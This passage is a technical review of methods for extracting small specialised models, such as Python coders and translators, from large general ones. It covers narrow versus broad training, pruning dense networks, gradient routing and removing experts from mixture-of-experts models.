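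Even when easier tasks are available, a network may not build on them. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, argue that the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by how often the skill is needed in the data. In theory, *x*⁸ is hard to learn directly but easy for a network that can square a number, because it can square three times. They tested the idea on a two-level parity task. When the composite tasks appeared 1.1 times as often as the simple ones, networks learned the simple ones first. When they appeared five times as often, networks learned most of the composites first, apparently directly. Unlike the 16-bit parity, these composites were small enough to learn that way. How much breadth a specialist needs therefore depends on whether its hardest skills can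 practically be learned directly, and nobody has yet listed the Python skills that can.

### Specialists trained from scratch

Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, trained 12 kinds of model from scratch on issue reports, forum posts and similar text, with the code masked. They also gave existing general models further training on the same text. After fine-tuning on 20 tasks, such as recognising bug reports, the models trained from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens averaged 9.4 points below the original general models. Further training improved the general models by about 2 points.

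Two failed runs account for much of that deficit. BERT large and RoBERTa large, both older text-classification models, scored about 40 points lower when trained from scratch. Without them, the average deficit is about 3.5 points. Some small models had no deficit. RoBERTa base, with 125 million parameters, scored 73.3% after training from scratch on 11.7 billion tokens, compared with 71.1% for the original general model and 73.5% for that model after the same amount of further training. But a Llama model with 3.2 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens, scored 8 points lower than the original.

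The budgets also exclude the general models' earlier training. That is reasonable for a developer who can download a general model for free, but it means the comparison doesn't show that broad training is better than the same amount of narrow training.

In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) counted all the training when they compared specialists with a general model. They divided a large web collection into 16 domains and trained one specialist for each. At 1.3 billion parameters, specialists with no shared general training did much worse than a single general model trained on the same total number of tokens. About 40 billion tokens of shared training before the split was enough for the specialists to match the general model, and with a larger training budget and a later split they did better.

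Shared training also gives each specialist more data. If 16 specialists divide 120 billion tokens and share nothing, each trains on only 7.5 billion, while a shared general model trains on all 120 billion. This difference may explain the whole benefit of sharing. A developer who wants only one specialist doesn't have to divide the budget, and Seto and colleagues recommend training it on the target domain for as long as the data last. Among models with 125 million parameters, which had plenty of data for their size, specialists with no shared training did better.

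Narrow training therefore seems to work when the network is small and the domain data are plentiful. In another example, from medical imaging, *Borrowed Models & Synthetic Pre-Training* (2026) cites work in which training on about 2 million ultrasound images gave better results than training on 140 million ordinary photographs. These results are encouraging for small specialists, but the language tests were mostly classification and multiple-choice questions. They are weak evidence about tasks like writing a long program, where skills are more likely to depend on one another.

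Specialised models described as trained from scratch may also have been trained on general text. BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter finance model, was trained on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text, according to *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (2025).

### Can other subjects make a model better at code?

If skills are shared across domains, a coding model might benefit from data without code. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models from scratch on a 10-trillion-token dataset, with and without its mathematics. When they removed the mathematics, they replaced it with more of the other data to keep the total amount of training fixed. Including mathematics raised scores by 37% on problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and by 11% on LiveCodeBench,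 another test of competitive programming. It lowered scores by 17% on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can work out what a piece of code does, and by 6% on MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises.

So a specialist for everyday scripts might do better without training on mathematics, while one for difficult algorithms would do worse without it. This fits the idea that harder skills depend more on broad training, although no model in the experiment was trained on code alone.

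Results in the other direction are mixed. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) compared existing models and found that those with 15–25% code in their training data did best at reasoning in ordinary language. Zhao and colleagues found that including code lowered mathematics scores by 14% on average. But they removed only standalone programs and kept text that mixes code with explanation, which they suspect produced much of the benefit that earlier studies attributed to code. If they are right, worked explanations may matter more than the subject, and a narrow dataset could include many such explanations. Some of the benefit of breadth may not come from knowledge. *Borrowed Models & Synthetic Pre-Training* also describes language models that were first trained on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to fixed rules, with no language in the data.

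### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

Some difficult tasks do not require a broadly trained model. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained networks of 5 to 7 million parameters from scratch on puzzles. Her Tiny Recursive Model has two layers, which it applies repeatedly. It keeps a current answer and working notes, both stored as lists of numbers. In each round, it updates the notes several times and then uses them to revise the answer. It can run for up to 16 rounds, and during training it receives a correction after each one.

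The best version solved 87.4% of 423,000 new Sudoku puzzles after training on 1,000 very hard ones, each shuffled in 1,000 ways that respect the rules. Another version solved 85.3% of large mazes and 44.6% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark that requires inferring a rule from two or three examples. It scored 7.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

The correction after each round may partly serve the same purpose as atomic subtasks do for parity, since the network only has to improve on its last answer instead of finding the solution in one go. An analysis of the model's predecessor found that such corrections raised its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 from 19% to 39%. Jolicoeur-Martineau has no theory of why the repetition helps so much, but suspects that it reduces overfitting, the memorising of training examples.

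These networks are extremely narrow. Each type of puzzle needs its own training run, and the design that did best on Sudoku solved none of the mazes. For ARC, the network also learns a separate list of numbers for each puzzle, so it can't attempt a new puzzle until it has learned a list for it. The networks give a single fixed answer, which suits Sudoku but not a request for a program that could be written in many ways. Sudoku has complete rules and an easy way to turn one example into a thousand. A model specialised in Python has neither, because what a user wants from a program depends on the world outside the code.

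### Breadth for learning and breadth for use

A coding model may learn loops from beginners' exercises and never need the exercises again. If it learns English from novels, it can forget the plots, but it still needs English to read comments and bug reports. The exercises and plots are needed only during training, and the makers of the general model have usually already done that training. The specialist needs English whenever it is used, so English takes up parameters in every copy.

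The results of Zhao and colleagues don't show whether the model uses mathematics while it solves competitive programming problems or only learned from mathematics how to follow a long argument. One way to find out is to take a general model that can already solve such problems, remove as many of its other capabilities as possible, and test whether it can still solve them.

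## Pruning a dense model down to one task

Pruning is the most direct way to try to get a small specialised model from a large general one. The general model can already do the task, so it doesn't matter that some skills are nearly impossible to learn from narrow data. The difficulty is instead in choosing what to delete.

### Scoring the components

Michaud and colleagues start by giving every component a score. They delete one component *g*, such as a neuron, measure the loss *L* on the target task, and put the component back. The *ablation score* is the size of the change:

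*s*(*g*) = |*L*(θ without *g*) − *L*(θ)|.

Here θ is the set of all the model's parameters, and *L* is the loss averaged over many samples of the task. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.3000 nats on Python. If deleting neuron A raises the loss to 1.3040 and deleting neuron B raises it to 1.3001, B should be pruned first. The formula ignores the sign of the change, so a neuron whose removal would greatly lower the loss also gets a high score and is kept.

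Exact scores are expensive. Llama-3.2-1B has about 131,000 MLP neurons, and each one needs its own pass over the samples. The *attribution score* replaces all these passes with an estimate from a single gradient, whose entry for each parameter θᵢ is written ∂*L*/∂θᵢ. Deleting a component moves each of its parameters from θᵢ to zero, a change of −θᵢ. If the loss changed at a constant rate along the way, the total change would have the size

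*ŝ*(*g*) = |Σ (∂*L*/∂θᵢ) · (−θᵢ)|,

with the sum running over the parameters of *g*. The engineer computes the gradient once and reuses it for every component.

The engineer then deletes the lowest-scoring components first until the network is small enough, and finishes with recovery training on the task. The method is greedy in that it scores each component as if all the others would stay. If two neurons do the same job, each may score close to zero because the other is still there, and the engineer may then delete both.

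### The group lasso

An engineer can also prepare the network before cutting it, by training it further on the task with a penalty on its weights. The group lasso penalty adds up the lengths of the components' weight vectors, so that training minimises

*L*(θ) + λ Σ √(Σ θᵢ²),

where the inner sum runs over the parameters of one component, the outer sum runs over all components, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each component feels a pull towards zero that stays equally strong however small its weights become. If a component does nothing for the task, no gradient pulls the other way, and it shrinks until the engineer can delete it safely.

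The penalty should also gather a skill into fewer neurons. Suppose *n* identical neurons share a job that one could do. A neuron's effect depends on the size of its in-weights multiplied by the size of its out-weights. If the job needs a total product of *p*, each neuron must supply *p*/*n*, so its weight vector must have length at least √(2*p*/*n*). The minimum total penalty is therefore √(2*pn*), which is twice as large for four neurons as for one. The more common penalty on squared weights has a minimum of 2*p* however many neurons share the job, so it doesn't favour using fewer.

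### Parities, digits and Python

Michaud and colleagues first tried pruning to one task on small networks that had learned two separate compositional parity skills. Each skill combined three groups of three bits, and the two skills shared no task bits. They wanted to keep skill A and remove skill B. Deleting neurons by their ablation scores soon ruined A, but 1,000 steps of recovery training on A's composite samples restored it, even at higher levels of pruning. That is too little training to learn A from scratch, so part of the original mechanism must have survived.

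B often survived too. After the researchers had pruned as much as they could without losing A, a little training on B could restore some of the accuracy on B. How entangled the skills were varied a lot with the random seed, and in some networks the same procedure removed B permanently. When the researchers first trained a network on A with the group lasso for 10,000 steps, they could delete more neurons without losing A, and they could no longer restore B at any level of pruning.

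The second experiment used handwritten digits, and the narrow task was to classify the even ones. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and classified 98.7% of test images correctly. Michaud and colleagues compared how many neurons and training images each method needed to produce a specialist with 97% accuracy. Pruning with either attribution scores or the group lasso beat both distillation and training from scratch, although the group lasso was very sensitive to its settings. Hard pruning could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, but distillation and training from scratch couldn't. Networks that small can evidently do the task, so those two methods failed because training didn't find the right weights.

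To make a Python model, the researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B by removing both MLP neurons and entries of the residual stream. The mildest cut in the main comparison removed half of each, and the most severe cuts removed 90% or more of the neurons. They compared the pruned models with new networks of nine sizes, some trained from scratch on Python and some distilled from Llama-3.1-8B. The pruned models had a much lower loss than new networks of the same size given the same amount of Python text. The group lasso helped less than it had in the parity networks. It made Llama easier to prune, but pruning straight away and then retraining was more efficient overall.

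As in Peña and Herbold's comparison, the equal budgets don't count the general model's earlier training, which the pruned model inherits, while the distilled students started from random weights. The result therefore doesn't show that pruning would beat distillation into a student that starts from trained weights. Engineers often combine the two methods by pruning and distilling in turn.

Michaud and colleagues list other limits. They didn't tune the training settings for each size of student, so the students were probably worse than they could have been. They used a simple greedy pruning method, and a more sophisticated one might separate skills better. They also didn't test the digit and Python specialists outside the narrow task, so it is unclear how much unrelated knowledge, such as Roman history, the pruned Llama retained.

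### Deleting components at random

As a control, Michaud and colleagues deleted components at random. Attribution pruning did better at first, but the most surprising result was that recovery training closed the gap. In one comparison, they removed 50% of the neurons and 20% of the stream entries, leaving a little over half of Llama's parameters. After 5,365 steps of recovery training, the model pruned by attribution was back at the original loss of about 1.3 nats, and the randomly pruned model was at 1.301.

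If Llama's Python skill sat in one set of neurons, random pruning should have destroyed about half of that set. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Randomness in LLM Pruning*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found random pruning hard to beat, particularly when they removed only a small share of the model.

Perhaps the skill is spread over nearly all the components, so that one half of the network is about as useful as another. Michaud and colleagues lean towards this view because they found no division into "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, at least none detectable with attribution scores. Some other work also finds that tasks share most of a network. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (Liu, Laux and colleagues, 2026) studied a network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle towards different animals, and found that only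 about 1.5% of its weights distinguished one target from another. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selected a language model's weights for opposite personality types, such as introvert and extrovert, and the selections differed by only about 1%. But steering to a crab and steering to a shell are nearly the same task. The personality scores also multiply each weight's size by the activity of its input, and since the sizes are the same for both personalities, the selections would overlap considerably even if the two personalities relied on different weights.

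Alternatively, the skill may be fairly local and the attribution score too crude to find it. Michaud and colleagues compared attribution scores with exact ablation scores in Llama. The correlation between their logarithms was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for entries of the residual stream, so choosing stream entries by attribution was close to choosing them at random. Scores also become less accurate as pruning proceeds. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) rescored the surviving components of pruned Llama models. The new ranking had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the old one after a 10% cut, but only 0.69 to 0.77 after a 50% cut. Components in the middle of the ranking moved most.

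Recovery training could also account for most of the pruned model's skill. A pruned Llama still has usable representations of words and much of its general machinery for handling text. These may be a good starting point for relearning Python, even if no Python circuit has survived intact. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Pruning* describes an extreme case, in which networks lost random weights before any training and could still match full networks afterwards, so all their skill must have come from training.

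The skill is probably not spread perfectly evenly. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) pruned versions of the Qwen2.5 language model that its developers had specialised in mathematics or code. They scored each MLP neuron by how much more active it was on the model's own subject than on ordinary dialogue and questions about short passages. Deleting the lowest-scoring neurons did less damage than deleting random ones, in every model and at every level of pruning. Deleting the top 10% destroyed performance completely. But they compared against random deletion before any retraining, and attribution was also ahead at that stage in the Llama experiment. The collapse shows that the top neurons are necessary, but they could be necessary for more than mathematics or code.

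Some knowledge seems to be confined to a very small part of a model. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling a single attention head could stop models of up to a billion parameters from reciting memorised passages. But a memorised passage is much narrower than the ability to write Python, so this result may be a poor guide to how localised that ability is.

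Twin models could separate the three explanations. A researcher would train two general models in the same way, except that one never sees Python, then prune both and give them the same short recovery training on Python. The recovery training has to be short, as in the parity experiment, because the twin without Python will eventually learn it from enough examples. If that twin learned Python about as fast as the other recovered it, the pruned model was mainly a good starting point. If it stayed far behind, some of the original skill had survived, and the next step would be to try a better way of choosing components, such as recomputing exact ablation scores after every small cut. A lasting advantage for this method over random deletion would show that the attribution score was too crude. If exact scores gave no advantage, the skill would most likely be spread throughout the network.

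Researchers can also test a scoring method on a model when they already know which weights hold the relevant information. *LACUNA* (2026) describes language models trained to store personal details, such as people's birth cities, in a chosen 5% of their weights. A good scoring method should identify those weights. The researchers also tried 1% and 2%, but models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters then failed to memorise enough of the details. A method that passes this test might still fail on Python, because ordinary training doesn't confine what a model learns about Python to a chosen set of weights.

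### How much can a language model lose?

The loss on Python text can return to its old level while the model writes worse programs. Siam and colleagues tested their pruned coding models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with hidden tests. They measured the share of problems solved at the first attempt, before and after fine-tuning on about 7,000 examples:

| MLP neurons deleted | 7B model, pruned | 7B model, fine-tuned | 1.5B model, pruned | 1.5B model, fine-tuned |
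|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | – | 62.8% | – |
| 10% | 79.3% | 82.3% | 45.1% | 50.6% |
| 20% | 65.9% | 78.0% | 32.9% | 44.5% |
| 35% | 43.3% | 68.3% | 6.7% | 31.1% |

These numbers are much less encouraging than those for Llama, which recovered its original loss with half its neurons removed. Several differences could explain this. The fine-tuning was light and used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The Qwen models had already specialised in code, so they may have had fewer spare neurons. A program has to be correct throughout, whereas an occasional bad token barely affects average loss. Llama also got a lot of extra Python training during recovery that the original model never had, which makes it easier to match the original's loss.

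Pruning harmed the smaller model more at every level, which suggests that the larger one has more redundancy. It also made the models worse at ending their answers. After a 30% cut, the 7B mathematics model repeated itself or failed to end its answer on nearly every problem, yet 69% of its answers were correct, because it often solved the problem first and then kept writing. Fine-tuning reduced these failures to 23%.

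Salim and colleagues found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B. A 30% cut lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 0.74 to 0.41, while its knowledge and reasoning scores declined more gradually. They suspect that much of the apparent loss of skill in pruned models is a failure to answer in the expected form. In their experiments, mathematics problems were the best data for deciding what to delete, but general instructions were better for recovery training, even when the test was mathematics. The recovery gains averaged about one percentage point or less, and they tested only one target task, with one run per setting. Even so, doing all the recovery training on plain Python files may be risky for a coding assistant.

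Which parts of the model are repaired may also matter. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) describes a method that restores the information lost by the attention heads it identifies as most important for recovery. A LLaMA-7B model with 40% of its structure removed averaged 59.6% accuracy after task-specific repair with this method, 3.4 points more than with LoRA.

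Whole layers are harder to do without. Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026), in *TAPIOCA*, fine-tuned models with 8 billion and 120 billion parameters on mathematics, then looked for layers they could remove without retraining. Removing any layer reduced accuracy on the kind of mathematics used for fine-tuning. On a different set of mathematics questions, removing layers raised the smaller model's accuracy from 36.7% to 44.1%. Their explanation is that some layers make fine adjustments that help on familiar inputs and distort unfamiliar ones. If so, an engineer who chooses layers using typical examples of a task may keep the ones that reduce accuracy on unusual examples. Retraining after removing layers could still restore the lost accuracy.

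### Training a network to be cut

Ordinary training does little to keep a network's skills in separate places. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, suspect that it is very hard to find the exact part of a trained network responsible for a task, so they decide in advance where each skill should go.

In ordinary training, the gradient travels backwards from the loss through every connection, and any weight it reaches can change. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient at chosen points by a number, usually 0 or 1, that depends on the training example. Multiplying by 0 blocks the gradient, so only a chosen part of the network learns from that example, though the whole network still takes part in each prediction. After training, the engineer can delete that part.

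Cloud and colleagues tried this on a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 tokens related to virology and confined what the model learned from them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons initially made the model much worse on both ordinary web text and biology. They repaired the model with a little training on web text, then tried to restore its knowledge of biology by retraining it on two relevant documents. Its loss on text related to biological weapons stayed 0.18 nats above the original model's, compared with 0.03 for web text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the calculation hardly changed the result, so the neurons had learned more than the chosen words.

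The researchers call this effect absorption. Once some neurons have learned about viruses, they also improve the model's predictions on related unlabelled text, which leaves less error there for other neurons to learn from. An engineer therefore doesn't need to label every document about a subject to gather most of the model's knowledge of it in the same neurons.

As the researchers routed more data, performance got worse on the material they wanted to keep. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports a similar problem with a related method for confining memorised text. The resulting model was worse than an ordinary one even before anyone deleted the memorising neurons, and deleting them did more harm the longer the model had trained.

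Later versions needed less extra compute. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved some neurons and attention heads for biology while training a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. They switched off the biology part on some of the other articles, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. The model needed about 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. After the biology part was deleted, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology to relearn the subject, about as many as models trained without the biology articles. A model whose biology knowledge was removed with a standard unlearning method needed only 13 million.

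Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each specialised subject its own small module beside a large shared core. One network had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a module left the network about as weak in that subject as a network that had never trained on it, and this held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When half the training data had no labels, the method removed subjects much better than filtering the training data did. On the unwanted subjects, the filtered models were as good as an ordinary model after 85% of its training, while the modular network was only as good as one after 60%.

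These methods require control over the general model's training, which an engineer who downloads Llama doesn't have. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the idea to already trained models of up to 32 billion parameters by adding removable neurons. But those neurons hold only what the model learns after they are added, so they can't isolate a Python skill it already has.

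Another problem is that gradient routing has mostly been used to remove a small subject from a large model, whereas a specialist needs to keep a small subject and lose nearly everything else. In the network that Roland and colleagues built, each module was a tenth of the size of the core's MLP blocks, and the core always stayed on. A Lisp specialist made of the core and one module would therefore be hardly smaller than the whole network. An older design called DEMix has no shared core and gives every subject its own full block. It did badly when some subjects had little data, because each block had to learn the basics of language for itself. The minimum size of a specialist made with gradient routing therefore depends on how far an engineer can shrink the shared core, which Roland and colleagues kept at about the size of an ordinary network.

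## Removing experts from mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks a few experts to process each token. An engineer can run the model on a task, record which experts the router picks, and delete the ones it rarely picks. A dense Llama model has no router, so the engineer has to use gradients to work out which neurons matter for a task such as writing Python.

### How a router chooses experts

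The router in each layer is a matrix with one row per expert. It multiplies the token's stream *x* by every row, which gives each expert a score, and converts the scores into weights. Only the *k* experts with the highest scores run. The layer then adds their weighted outputs to the stream:

Σ *g*ⱼ(*x*) · *f*ⱼ(*x*).

Here *f*ⱼ(*x*) is the output of expert *j*, *g*ⱼ(*x*) is its weight, and the sum runs over the chosen experts. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has 24 layers with 32 experts each, and uses four experts in each layer per token.

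To remove an expert, an engineer deletes its parameters and its row in the router. Tokens that would have gone to it then go to the expert with the next-highest score. Experts are more natural units to remove than neurons because the network already leaves most of them unused on any one token, and because another expert takes the place of a deleted one, which doesn't happen with neurons. Experts also hold most of the parameters, so deleting them saves a lot of memory, though little compute per token.

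Some common pruning code rescales the surviving experts' weights as if the deleted experts had never existed. In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) found that this rescaling lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 8.5 points on two models trained without it.

### A translator cut out of GPT-OSS

Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, argue that translation needs little of a general model's factual knowledge or mathematics. They had GPT-OSS-20B translate English passages into German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic. For each expert, they then calculated the routing mass, which is the average weight the router gave that expert over all the tokens, counting zero for tokens not routed to that expert.

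They then kept the most experts in the layers where the router's choice of experts differed most between English and the other language. Earlier work had found these layers mostly near the start and end of the network. Within each layer, the researchers deleted the experts with the lowest routing mass. They also briefly retrained the most heavily pruned models on 10,000 translations generated by the original model.

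The scores below come from xCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 1. Output that is too broken to evaluate gets a 0.

| Experts deleted | Parameters | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 billion | .942 | – |
| 50% | 11.3 billion | .930 | – |
| 69% | 7.8 billion | .859 | .904 |
| 75% | 6.6 billion | – | .902 |
| 87.5% | 4.2 billion | – | .871 |

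After a 75% cut and retraining, the score was still .039 below the baseline, although according to the abstract retraining recovers baseline performance. An 87.5% cut leaves only four experts in each layer, and the router has to use all of them, so the model is an ordinary dense network. Before retraining, this version failed on every input. Afterwards it scored .930 on translation into English, close to the original's .958, but only .812 on translation out of English, compared with the original's .926.

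Three of the five languages in these averages, Russian, Spanish and Mandarin, were not used to choose the experts, yet the pruned models handled them about as well as the languages that were. All three were used in the retraining, so only the scores without retraining are evidence about unfamiliar languages. Different languages need largely the same experts. When the researchers chose a quarter of the experts separately for each calibration language, two selections shared on average 74% of their combined experts, compared with 16% for random selections. The chosen experts also suited other kinds of text, including European Union documents in German, technical Bengali, and Egyptian song lyrics and novels.

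Deleting half the experts at random cut the average score on the four calibration languages from .883 to .377, whereas using routing mass to choose which experts to delete kept it at .864. But Martin and colleagues didn't retrain the randomly pruned model, and in Llama, retraining closed the gap between random and careful pruning.

Heavily pruned models often fail by producing malformed text, looping endlessly while they reason, or never giving a final answer. The translations they do finish can still score well, although these may just be the easier ones. Martin and colleagues conclude that pruning disrupts the model's ability to carry out the task more than its knowledge of languages. This disruption cannot fully explain the results for Bengali and Egyptian Arabic. After a 75% cut and retraining on those two languages, only 0.05% of outputs failed, compared with 0.97% for the original model,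 but translation quality was still noticeably lower than the original's.

### A purpose-trained translator of the same size

TranslateGemma-4B, a translation model with 4.3 billion parameters, scores .945 on the same test, slightly above the full GPT-OSS and well above the pruned model with 4.2 billion parameters, which scores .871. On a second test set, WMT24++, TranslateGemma scores .852, the full GPT-OSS .830 and the pruned model .747.

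A network of about 4 billion parameters can therefore translate as well as GPT-OSS, so its size doesn't explain why the pruned model translates worse. Perhaps the deleted experts held something useful, or perhaps 10,000 examples were too few to reorganise what was left. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because TranslateGemma had far more training on translation. A fairer test would give the pruned model the same training, but Martin and colleagues lacked the resources.

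TranslateGemma's developers adapted an existing small general model, so it too had broad training and is not an argument for training on the narrow task alone. For someone who wants a good translator of this size, adapting a small general model is currently better than cutting down a large one.

The comparison also makes translation look like an easy test of extraction. If a model with 4.3 billion parameters can match one with 20.9 billion, most of GPT-OSS's parameters probably contributed little to translation. Code and mathematics are harder tests, because larger models tend to have a clearer advantage there.

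### Choosing experts for code

Routing mass favours experts that the router uses often. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, proposed a score that ignores how often the router picks an expert and measures how much the expert contributes when picked:

*S*ⱼ = the average of *g*ⱼ(*x*) · ‖*f*ⱼ(*x*)‖ over the tokens sent to expert *j*,

where ‖*f*ⱼ(*x*)‖ is the length of the expert's output vector. Suppose expert A handles 20% of tokens, with a weight of 0.25 and an output of length 1, while expert B handles 1% of tokens, with a weight of 0.3 and an output of length 5. Routing mass is 0.05 for A and 0.003 for B, so B goes first. REAP gives A 0.25 and B 1.5, so A goes first. The reasoning is that when a substitute takes over from a deleted expert, the error on that token can be no larger than the deleted expert's weight times the combined length of the two outputs. A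 low score keeps that limit low on the tokens that used the expert.

Lasby and colleagues applied REAP to Kimi-K2, a model with a trillion parameters, using mostly code and records of software agents at work to choose which experts to remove. Removing half the experts, without retraining, lowered the average coding score only from 63.1% to 62.4%. The score on SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real bugs in software projects, rose from 55.4% to 57.6%. Other abilities declined more. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 78.0% to 64.3%, and the score for using tools over several turns of conversation fell from 35.5% to 16.4%, although the data used to choose the experts included examples of tool use. When the researchers used general web text instead of code to choose the experts, coding scores fell sharply, in some models to zero.

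No rule for scoring experts works best for every model. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, pruned two open models for coding by removing half their experts. On HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, pruning with REAP left Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 89.6%, compared with 89.0% before, but lowered Gemma-4-26B-A4B from 92.7% to 76.2%. Pruning by routing mass instead kept Gemma at 89.0%. With three quarters of the experts removed, Qwen still solved 78.7% of the problems when pruned with REAP, but collapsed when pruned by routing mass. The half-size Qwen that maintained its HumanEval+ score still lost 4.5 points on MBPP+, a broader set of Python exercises, and its perplexity on general chat rose from 5.2 to 12.0.

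Jha also tried to make a coding specialist by keeping the experts that matter much more for code than for general text. Half-size Qwen then solved only 20.1% of the HumanEval+ problems, compared with 31.1% when half its experts were chosen at random. His explanation is that this rule removes the experts that every subject relies on, including those that handle syntax and formatting. A coding specialist evidently needs those experts too, which fits the idea of a core that all tasks share.

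The randomly pruned Qwen had a lower perplexity on code than the full model, 4.82 against 5.38, but solved only about a third as many of the problems. The randomly pruned Llama that recovered its loss on Python was tested only on loss, so it may also solve fewer problems than its full model.

Multiple-choice tests can mislead in a similar way. Ali and colleagues deleted a quarter of the experts from three models and replaced each with its average output. The models kept 92–97% of their multiple-choice accuracy, but only 5–65% of their score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and at most 17% of their coding scores. Using mathematical text to choose which experts to remove helped greatly. One of the models, OLMoE, kept 97% of its GSM8K score after losing half its experts this way, with the router simply sending tokens to the remaining ones. *OMP-MoE* (2026) reports similar results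 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model kept its full GSM8K score after a 50% cut calibrated on mathematics, and its score on HumanEval, a coding test, fell from 93.3% to 89.6% after a 50% cut calibrated on code.

### Pruning DeepSeek-R1 for one domain

The clearest measurements of damage outside the chosen domain come from Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*. They worked on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer. Their score also multiplies an expert's weight by the length of its output, but adds up the results over all tokens, and it counts a token for more if the experts change its stream a lot. Just 25 problems from a domain, together with the model's own answers, were enough to choose the experts. The table gives scores in per cent after they deleted half of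 them:

| Experts chosen for | Maths (AIME 2024) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | Agent tasks (AgentBench-OS) | Medicine (USMLE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 40.5 | 92.7 |
| Maths | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 3.5 | 46.4 |
| Code | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 16.0 | 41.8 |
| Science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 4.2 | 75.9 |
| All domains | 75.9 | 57.6 | 70.4 | 34.2 | 91.2 |

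Each specialist does about as well as the full model in its own domain and much worse elsewhere, though the drop is smaller between related subjects, such as mathematics and science. The half-size model in the last row, with experts chosen for all the domains at once, came close to the specialists on most of these tests. It did badly on a finance exam, where it scored 58.0% against the full model's 82.1%. Much of what the researchers removed was therefore redundant for nearly everything, and narrowing the task let them remove only a little more. The maths specialist's poor medical score is due to which experts they kept, since a model of the same size could handle both subjects.

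Specialising might matter more when more experts are removed, but deeper cuts also reduce performance within the target domain. With a quarter of its experts, R1 still scored 72.8% on AIME when pruned for mathematics, but only 42.5% on LiveCodeBench when pruned for code and 26.6% on the medical exam when pruned for medicine.

Jha deleted three quarters of Qwen's experts and looked for the cause of such losses. If the pruned model failed a problem because particular experts were missing, the full model should have relied more on those experts for that problem. But the share of routing weight that the full model gave to the deleted experts was only about one percentage point higher on problems the pruned model failed than on those it solved. The pruned model seems to have become weaker in general rather than losing specific pieces of coding knowledge, which doesn't fit well with the idea that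 each skill sits in its own few experts.

Pruned models also make mistakes in the format and language of their answers. *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) tested REAP on real tasks from Hostinger, a web-hosting company. After REAP removed half of Qwen3-30B's experts, the model's score for writing marketing emails fell from 70.2 to 45.3 out of 100. Over 90% of that loss came from emails that broke a basic requirement, such as having a layout narrow enough for a phone. The emails that met the requirements were nearly as good as before. When asked for a description in Spanish, pruned versions sometimes began "This dominio es", copying the first word from the English instructions. The paper also tested averaging similar experts instead of deleting them. This did worse than REAP in 16 of 20 comparisons, perhaps because an averaged expert blends functions that the router used to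 apply separately.

### Do experts specialise by topic?

Experts in DeepSeek-R1 specialise by subject to some extent. Dong and colleagues found that the 16 most heavily weighted experts in a layer were largely different for mathematics, science and code. When they deleted the experts that ranked in the top half for mathematics but not for the other two, the AIME score fell from 77% to 67%, while the coding score didn't fall. The model still kept most of its mathematical ability, which must therefore rest largely on parts that other subjects use too. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) found a similar mixture of shared and specialised experts. Of the eight most important experts per layer for each of five kinds of text, including code and mathematics, an average of 4.3 were the same for all five.

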